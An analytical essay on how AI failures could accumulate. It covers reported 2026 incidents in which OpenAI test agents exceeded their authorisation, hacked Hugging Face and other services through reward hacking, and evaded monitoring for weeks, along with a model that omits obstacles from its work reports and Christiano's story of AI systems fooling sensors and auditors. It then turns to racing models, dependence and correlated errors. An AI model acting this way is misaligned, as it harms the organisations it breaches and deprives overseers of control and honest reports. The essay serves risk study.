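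Meanwhile, total exposure to mistakes grows even if the systems improve. Suppose the bank's first agent gets one payment in 10,000 wrong and handles 1,000 payments a day. It makes a mistake about every ten days, and a clerk corrects it. Its successor is twice as reliable, so the bank trusts it with 200,000 payments a day. It makes ten mistakes a day, which gives the bank a hundred times as many to correct.

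The bank may still benefit, because it also processes two hundred times as many payments. If the mistakes stay small and unconnected, it can refund the customers and still make a net gain. The growth in exposure becomes dangerous if mistakes can combine, or if a later agent makes a kind of mistake that costs far more than a refund. A developer who weighs the benefits of the next system against the accidents so far tacitly assumes that past systems' faults predict the next one's, and so leaves out both possibilities.

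If a bank's AI agent sometimes invents a record this year, next year's agent probably will too, and the bank can make a fair guess at how often. But the harm from a fault also depends on what the agent is able to do. An agent that exceeds its instructions does little damage if it can only draft letters, and possibly a great deal if it can move money. The same fault can therefore cause far more harm in a later system that is able to do more.

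### What patches leave behind

Developers also fix faults, which should make each system safer than the last. In another failure story, published in 2021, Christiano describes people who take fixing faults seriously, do it well and still fail.

In the story, AI runs factories, investments and weapons that people no longer understand in detail, so they judge the systems by results. Some early results turn out to be false. One person's AI financial adviser puts his money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent earnings it never made. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the city's outgoing messages and make everything look fine.

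People repair each of these faults. They penalise the adviser if anyone later discovers fraud, correct the figures from the factory and penalise the factory for the difference, and check on the city by satellite. They audit the auditors and install more cameras. The systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as a problem, and the repairs work for years. The world becomes safer and richer by every measure people have.

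The weakness of the repairs is that a system can avoid a penalty either by doing no harm or by doing harm that nobody detects. As long as people's sensors are better than the systems' ability to fool them, a system has to do no harm to avoid a penalty. Eventually other AI systems design and build the sensors, and people cannot tell a real warning from a false one. When detection finally fails, no report shows the failure, and people end up dead or powerless.

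A simpler version of the problem can arise with ordinary software. Suppose an agent has 100 faults, and the developer finds 90 of them through testing and fixes them all. The agent is much safer and now passes every test, but this doesn't show how serious the remaining ten faults are, because the tests cannot find them. If the developer also trains the agent until it passes, some of the 90 may only have changed into a form that the tests miss.

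Christiano's story differs from his main expectation in that alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He expected people to have more time, measured by how much work gets done, and to make much more progress on the problem. When a reader asked why no AI would expose the others, he replied that people would train some systems to explain risks, and that this would help as long as people could follow the explanation. The story's ending is closer to an AI takeover than to a chaotic failure. Its long middle is the relevant part for a chaotic failure, because people become more confident after repairing every fault they could see.

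### Agents that left their tests

The events of 2026 partly test whether past faults are a good guide. In July, during evaluations of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent left a message for other agents on 12 May, although many were supposed to work alone, and that an agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant it was. Their staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the affected service, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again.

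On 11 July the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They reached dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into the servers and 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. The next day OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, and on 21 July it said so publicly. It locked away the research model that had done most of the damage and delayed some of its training. OpenAI says none of its customer data was affected, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other, unnamed services.

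In September another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that agents collecting data from US federal government websites had gone beyond their tasks. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of these cases may have been trivial, so the figure indicates the scale of the problem but not its severity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic both reported a series of incidents in which test versions of their models accessed other organisations' platforms.

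OpenAI attributes the July breach largely to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Researchers have seen this fault for at least a decade, and it usually amounts to a simple shortcut, such as finding the answer on a public website. OpenAI has found that the cheating becomes more elaborate as models become more capable. In the spring, a developer could have correctly predicted that the next model would cheat on its tests and still have been badly wrong to assume that the cheating would remain a nuisance.

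Developers can learn from such an incident. After this one, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a test modelled on one incident mainly shows that the new model would not repeat it. The improvement also did not carry over reliably to the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI held that model back in late September, partly because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation.

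OpenAI may also be unaware of some faults of this kind. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

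### Racing with known risks

So far developers have released risky systems because they underestimated the risk. Competition can lead them to do the same when they estimate it correctly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe this with a simple mathematical model. (Shulman is the same person who later argued with Christiano about how quickly things would go wrong.)

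In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

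Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of building a successful AI and there is no danger. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins about 60 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of its wins produce a successful AI, so its chance of success rises to about 54 per cent. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by cutting further.

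We can work out where the cutting stops. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting the other team win, so it gains εse/μ. On the other hand, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ / (en)

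With these numbers, s is one half, so the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team has a 25 per cent chance of success, half the chance it would have had if both had stayed completely safe. Both teams end up worse off by their own standards, even though neither has misjudged anything.

The risk is higher if the teams know more. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has good reason to take risks. In the two-team example, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. The winner's capability is 2/3 on average, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67 per cent. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, because a rival close behind would otherwise overtake it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The average lead is 1/3, and the risk is again 67 per cent.

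The same formulas give the following risks of disaster for other cases, all with μ = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Less hostility reduces the risk in every row, and more teams increase it. But Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams can reduce the risk only when teams know just their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.

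These percentages are not forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their benchmark scores, and their best models are close together, so the bottom row fits them best. A leader with a lead of 0.05 and an enmity of 1 would choose a safety level of 0.05, which means a 95 per cent risk of disaster. Real developers do not behave like that. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A company that cared only about its narrow lead would not use that much computing power on monitoring.

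The paper's model leaves out customers. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that teams have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to be useful. A bank won't pay for an agent that ignores its instructions, so some safety work helps a developer win. Someone in the discussion also suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator that fined careless winners, for example, would make cutting corners less attractive.

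The teams also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot change course after a frightening accident midway through the race. OpenAI changed course this way in July. The modeled race ends with a single AI that either works or causes a disaster, whereas a chaotic failure comes from many releases, many buyers and faults that no single company fully sees. The model still gives a reason why a developer with good intentions and an accurate view of the risk might release a system earlier than it would like, but not an estimate of how often this happens.

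### Whether the pauses refute the premise

In his scenario, Hobbhahn thought it extremely unlikely that any company would voluntarily pause. Taken literally, that assumption no longer holds, because OpenAI has since paused twice and Anthropic has paused some of its training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that point. OpenAI paused again after the incident in September.

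A weaker version of the argument still holds, because the pauses were short and let a lot of work continue. The second, which ended on 1 October, lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Together the two lasted 25 days. On the faster estimates, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, so stopping all progress on those days would have delayed it by about a fifth of a doubling period. But progress did not stop. OpenAI said the summer pause "did not halt all research", and Fortune reports that work on products for customers continued.

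OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure, so the cost is hard to judge. Its release schedule suggests the delays were manageable. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* notes that GPT-6 Astra came out a little under two months after the company's previous major models, and speculates that it might be the last big release for a while. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November.

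Both pauses mainly affected training and left existing products available to customers. For example, customers were still using GPT-5.6 Sol when GPT-6 Astra came out. A research model did most of the damage in July, but agents running on Sol also took part, and OpenAI later found in its own test that Sol went beyond its authorised target nearly half the time when its normal safeguards were off. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the safeguards are on in normal use. Hobbhahn describes this reasoning, in which a known fault remains acceptable because another layer of protection seems good enough.

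GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against him. OpenAI found that the model fell short in staying within the limits of its authorisation and in telling users what it had done, and decided not to release it, even though the company was in what Bloomberg calls a heated battle with Anthropic for business customers. A developer that released models whenever the benefits seemed larger than the harm would probably have released this one. The commercial loss was limited, though, since the replacement was ready within two months and arrived days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

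The replacement also has a known fault. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. OpenAI published this finding and released the model anyway. It may still be the right choice for many customers, since they can check the work themselves and the model is cheaper and more capable.

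But a chaotic failure could start from this kind of fault. Suppose the bank's agent cannot match 300 payments to an account, and reports only that the day's checks are complete. The next agent reads the report and releases the money. Neither agent has escaped or attacked anyone, so nobody at the developer would think of pausing. The 2026 pauses show that developers will stop when an agent breaks into another company, and the case of GPT-6.1 shows that they will sometimes stop earlier. Developers have not yet shown that they will stop for small faults that become serious only when thousands of firms rely on the same agent, and it isn't clear that a single developer could recognise those faults in time.

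## When dependence makes withdrawal costly

If developers miss a small fault, their customers can still limit the damage by switching the agent off. This becomes harder in the third stage of the sequence, because by then there may be nobody left who can do the agent's work.

### Adoption, reliance and dependence

A firm *adopts* AI when it first uses it, *relies* on AI when it plans its work around it, and *depends* on AI when it can no longer work acceptably without it. The bank adopts its agent when a clerk starts using it to look for suspicious payments. It relies on the agent once it promises customers same-day transfers that only the agent can check fast enough. It doesn't yet depend on the agent, because the clerks could take over if customers accepted slower service for a while. It will depend on the agent once the clerks have left or forgotten how to do the work.

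People can disagree about what counts as working acceptably. A three-day transfer is fine for someone moving money into savings, but not for a firm that has to pay wages on Friday. A firm can also depend on AI without depending on a particular supplier. If the bank can install a rival's agent within a week, that agent is its fallback, provided the same fault hasn't disabled both.

### What it costs to switch off

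The cost of withdrawing an AI system is roughly

W = L × D + R

where L is the output lost per day, D is the number of days it takes to restore a fallback and R is the cost of rebuilding it.

Suppose the bank spent $3 million adopting its agent. Forty clerks used to check payments by hand, and every day without checks costs the bank $200,000 in lost fees and compensation. The clerks need two days to take over if the bank still employs them, but if it has dismissed them, it needs 120 days to hire and train replacements.

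| | Clerks kept | Clerks dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost per day | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Days to restore manual checks | 2 | 120 |
| Cost of rebuilding | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Cost of withdrawal | $450,000 | $26 million |

Once the clerks are gone, withdrawing the agent costs almost nine times as much as adopting it did, and the bank is dependent on it. Nearly all of the increase comes from the longer wait. The formula overstates the loss if the new clerks become useful gradually. If manual checks recover at a steady rate over the 120 days, the bank loses half as much output and withdrawal costs $14 million. But the formula leaves out the loss from customers who switch banks permanently.

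A short outage would not reveal the bank's dependence. If the agent fails for two days, the bank loses $400,000 in output with or without the clerks, because they would need two days to take over. If it fails for 30 days, the bank loses $450,000 with the clerks and $6 million without them. A bank that has had several brief outages may therefore think it is much safer than it is.

Dismissing the clerks can still be sensible for the bank. If keeping them costs $2 million a year and would save the bank $25.55 million in a long withdrawal, keeping them is worthwhile only if the chance of such a withdrawal is above about 8 per cent a year. But if the bank's customers would lose another $600,000 a day between them, keeping the clerks is worthwhile for the bank and its customers together at any chance above about 2 per cent. At a chance of 5 per cent, the bank saves money by dismissing the clerks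 but leaves its customers with a larger expected loss.

A cheaper option is for the bank to keep ten clerks, at $500,000 a year, who could train others in an emergency. If this cut the wait to 30 days and the cost of rebuilding to $1.5 million, withdrawal would cost $7.5 million instead of $26 million. The bank therefore partly chooses how dependent it becomes, though it may not notice this when it is under pressure to cut costs.

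### How far adoption has gone

Just over 21 per cent of American firms used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government working paper that TechInformed describes. The figure comes from a Census Bureau survey that runs every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and early May 2026, so adoption has been growing slowly.

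Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Dror Poleg, who charts the series, warns that the jump in November partly reflects the new question. But adoption was already rising quickly. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), the rate grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025.

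The Census figure weights every firm equally, so a bakery whose owner asked a chatbot for a slogan last week counts as much as a bank whose AI agents check every payment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI, but that those firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Your AI Reference (2026), using Census data, reports that 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees and 33.9 per cent of firms in finance and insurance used AI. Surveys of individuals give higher figures. Allen cites one from November 2025 in which about 41 per cent of respondents used generative AI for work, some perhaps without their employer's knowledge.

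*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. At organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. The answers were self-reported, and more than a third of those who answered questions about their own use of AI held top executive posts, so the results probably don't reflect the typical firm.

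Scaling is closer to reliance than occasional use is, but a firm that is scaling its use of AI may or may not be able to go back. In the same survey, about a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build it with coding agents. If nobody there understands the resulting code, the organisation may be unable to repair it without an agent. However, about a fifth said operating costs had constrained their use of AI, which suggests they could still cut back.

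Staff cuts can also turn reliance into dependence. In last year's survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. Tinkoff and colleagues found that only about half that share now report that it did. Most of these organisations probably still employ people who know the old process, although a firm can lose a specialist team without shrinking overall.

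The share of code that AI writes is another common measure, mainly at technology companies. A high share shows that programmers have changed how they work, but not whether they could find a mistake in the code without help. A line that an engineer planned and checked carefully also counts the same as one that nobody read.

### What happens to unaided skill

Even if no clerks are dismissed, they can lose their skill, and a fallback then takes longer to put in place. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The tool was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

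The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all by the same 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the tool switched on, the share was 25.3 per cent, also below the original level, though that difference could be due to chance.

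This could mean that the tool only partly made up for the skill the doctors had lost, or that something else had lowered both rates. The clinics' workload rose after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, nearly twice as many as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a decline. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may well look less carefully.

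A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
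| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse without the tool than it had been at the start. The trial is better evidence than the Polish study because it was prospective and much larger, but it cannot rule out a modest loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase.

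*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Even if that result is correct, the doctors still found adenomas in more than a fifth of patients when working without AI. Their worse performance matters to the patients whose growths they missed, but the clinics still had a working fallback, which a bank with no clerks would not have.

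The greater threat to the fallback may be that newcomers never learn the skill. Anthropic tested this in a randomised trial with 52 software developers, most of them junior, who had to write two features with a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant that could produce the correct code. A few minutes later, everyone took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding mistakes in code, a skill people need when they check an agent's work. The AI users finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

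Quiz scores seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding or had the AI fix their errors averaged below 40 per cent, while those who asked for explanations averaged 65 per cent or more. But each of these groups had only 12 people, and the developers chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have been more curious. The trial also tested memory within minutes, so it doesn't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a few weeks on the job.

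Other trials have had mixed results. Fan (2026) reviews them in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. In one trial, with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, those who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the control group but scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers led to an even larger gain in practice and no detectable loss in the exam. In another trial, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores. Fan concludes that the evidence cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because the trials are small and the large datasets on AI use don't include tests of what people can do alone.

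Comparisons without random assignment suggest that the effect of AI use on skill depends on the user. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. However, people who ask for help may be weaker to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-reliant practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests.

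AI therefore seems more likely to weaken the training of newcomers than to ruin the skills of experts, so dependence appears slowly. In the first years after the bank dismisses its clerks, it could probably hire some of them back and have them working within weeks. Twenty years later they will have retired, and the bank will have to teach a process that nobody has practised. Professions can slow this loss of skill. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* includes requirements for maintaining competence as well as acquiring it.

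### What happened when Italy lost ChatGPT

A sudden ban tests dependence more directly, because it removes the tool from people who had not planned to give it up. Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from its privacy regulator. Economists compared software developers there with developers in other countries.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that Italy's ban on ChatGPT briefly reduced the productivity of Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) uses data on more than 36,000 developers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe and finds that the effects differed with experience. *Beyond Code* (2025), summarising research on the ban, describes no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced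 developers improved when they lost access. One plausible explanation is that novices struggled to detect ChatGPT's mistakes on complex tasks.

This is evidence that the developers had adopted ChatGPT without depending on it, but it is weak evidence about AI agents in 2026. The ban came four months after ChatGPT's release, so employers had had little time to dismiss anyone or forget the old methods. Developers could also get round the ban by using a VPN to hide their location. And in early 2023 ChatGPT could not carry out a long task alone, so anyone who relied on it to write code still did much of the work themselves.

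### The case that there is time to adjust

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree that AI will transform society too quickly for people to cope. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compare it to electricity and the internet, which they also consider normal technologies despite their enormous effects. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: a method is invented, developers build it into products, early users adopt those products, and people and organisations later adapt. A language model is an invention, for example, and a code editor built on it is a product. A better model can be released overnight, but a bank still has to test any product that uses it, agree on who is liable for its mistakes and reorganise departments.

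On this view, adoption should be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor make good points about slow diffusion in safety-critical work and about the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably. The American data partly support them. Four in five firms said they had not used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks, and among firms with fewer than 20 employees, the share using AI barely changed between December and May.

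McKinsey's results on earnings suggest the same thing. Only 37 per cent of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as the year before, even though more organisations were scaling it. About 6 per cent attributed at least 5 per cent of earnings to AI and called its effect significant. If AI contributes so little to profit, it seems most firms could drop it without much harm.

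But the gain from having AI can be very different from the cost of losing it. The bank saves $2 million a year in wages by dismissing its clerks, but it then faces a withdrawal cost of $26 million. If competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers, its earnings won't rise, and the withdrawal cost will stay the same. McKinsey's finding is good evidence that AI has not yet made most firms much richer. It is weaker evidence that they could easily do without AI, though the small number of staff cuts suggests that many still could.

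Slow diffusion doesn't prevent dependence. Electricity took decades to spread, and hardly any business can now work without it. The slow pace gave people time to prepare, and hospitals, for instance, installed generators. But power cuts happen often enough that hospitals remember to test them. If an AI agent runs for three years without a serious fault, a bank gets no such reminders, and the clerks it keeps as backup look more like a waste of money each year.

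People also need to know what to prepare for. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a powerful technology's social effects are hard to predict from the technology alone. They note that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections did not happen. This unpredictability supports their case against confident forecasts of disaster, but it also means that people may spend the extra time preparing for the wrong problem.

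The strongest reason to worry despite low average adoption is that some firms matter far more than others. Suppose that 990 firms out of 1,000 could give up AI at a cost of $10,000 each, and that the other ten, all payment companies, would each lose $26 million, like the bank. Those ten would bear about 96 per cent of the total cost, even before counting the losses of everyone who uses them, but a survey that counts every firm equally would show 99 per cent of firms in no danger. A bakery that has never used AI is a non-user in the Census data, but it can't take card payments if the company that processes them has stopped working.

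It is unclear how dependent such critical firms are. The higher adoption rates in finance and among large firms are a reason for concern, but a bank can use AI widely in marketing and still check its payments by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right that the most dangerous uses will spread last, since regulators and insurers watch them most closely. We also don't know how many days a critical firm would need to restore its fallback. A bank that still employs clerks could estimate this by switching the agent off on a quiet Sunday and timing how long they take to clear the queue.

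## How shared models and tight coupling spread a fault

When one bank's AI agent fails, the bank's customers can often pay through another bank until the agent is repaired, but not if the agents at several hundred banks fail in the same hour. A fault can reach many firms because they all use the same model, or because one system passes bad information to the next.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left valves in their pipes closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. The control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve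 a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

Engineers had planned for most of these faults separately, but not for the combination. Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. It was *complex*, meaning that its parts could affect each other in ways that nobody had planned and the operators could not see. It was also *tightly coupled*, meaning that its parts were linked so directly that a fault in one quickly reached the next, before people could step in. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a timetable error can usually wait a few days. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well people run it.

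He thought better management could not solve the problem, because complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation. The people running a complex system need freedom to improvise, but tight coupling leaves them no time for that, so they need to follow a drill. Extra safety equipment helps with the faults its designers anticipate, but it also adds parts that can interact, like the backup pumps at Three Mile Island.

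Networks of AI agents could have both properties. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering to AI and stresses that each AI can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. In the earlier example, one agent reports that the day's checks are complete and another releases the money. The second agent does its job correctly, but the link between the two creates the hazard, so testing the second agent alone would not reveal it.

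Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, disagreed with Perrow. They studied organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few disasters, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that carrier crews combine two kinds of organisation that Perrow thought incompatible. Crews follow strict drills and ranks in routine work, but in an emergency the person who knows most takes charge, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In civil aviation, large American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person.

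Perrow's claim is hard to test against such records because "sooner or later" has no deadline. A system that has run for forty years without a disaster may be safe or just lucky. Scott Sagan tried to tell safety from luck in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying near misses with American nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, but he found many close calls, some of which involved safety measures. In 1968, for example, a bomber crashed near an early-warning radar in Greenland. It was flying there partly so that its crew could check whether the radar was still standing if contact was lost, and its crash could have been mistaken for an attack.

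The Berkeley studies show that people can run such systems well, but the crews they studied had advantages that people running AI agents lack. An aircraft carrier's crew practises the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly. A bank may replace its AI agent several times a year, and each new version can fail in ways that the staff have never seen. This reply to Perrow is therefore weaker for AI than for aviation, at least while AI progress stays fast.

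### The arithmetic of shared causes

Shared causes can make systems far more likely to fail together, even if no single system becomes less reliable. Suppose five banks each have a payment agent that fails on 1 per cent of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail on the same day is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, which is about once in 27 million years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause that disables all five, such as a bad update to a model they share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If p is the chance that one system fails and β is the share of its failures that come from the common cause, the chance that all n systems fail together is approximately

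P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes all n agents fail, and the second is the probability that they fail separately at the same time. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 1 in 1,000 and the second is almost zero, so all five agents now fail together about once every three years.

| Number of systems | Chance that all fail if independent | If a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
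|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 1,000 |

Backups beyond the second system hardly help, because none of them protects against the shared cause. Adding a hundred more agents of the same kind would leave the risk almost unchanged, while halving β would halve it.

A regulator who counted failures would not notice the difference. Each agent still fails on 1 per cent of days, and the chance that at least one of the five fails on a given day drops from 4.9 to 4.5 per cent, because more of the failures happen on the same days.

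The calculation assumes that all the agents are equally reliable, that their other failures are unconnected and that the shared cause always disables every one of them. The last assumption matters most. If the shared cause disabled each agent only half the time, but still accounted for a tenth of each agent's failures, all five would fail together on about 1 day in 15,000. That is much less often than 1 day in 1,000, but still hundreds of thousands of times more often than if the failures were independent. The value of β is also invented, because there are no records for AI agents like the decades of records that engineers use to estimate it for pumps and valves.

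### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A bank could try to reduce β by buying its backup from another supplier. This works well against an outage at one company, but less well against errors of judgement if different companies' models tend to make the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make the same errors, using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors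 even when their developers and architectures differed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Developers and customers increasingly use models to grade other models' work, and the paper found that such graders favoured models similar to themselves.

This matters for a bank that has one model check another. If an agent mishandles 1 per cent of payments and a second model catches 99 per cent of the mistakes, 1 payment in 10,000 goes wrong. If the second model shares the flaws that cause 30 per cent of the mistakes, it misses those, and about 30 payments in 10,000 go wrong. The check still catches most mistakes, but it is much weaker than the bank would expect from testing the two models separately.

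The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often one fails when the other does and is not an estimate of β. Answering multiple-choice questions also differs from handling payments, and a bank can give its two models different instructions and data. Still, the studies show that having different suppliers is poor evidence that two models will fail independently.

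### Failures between agents

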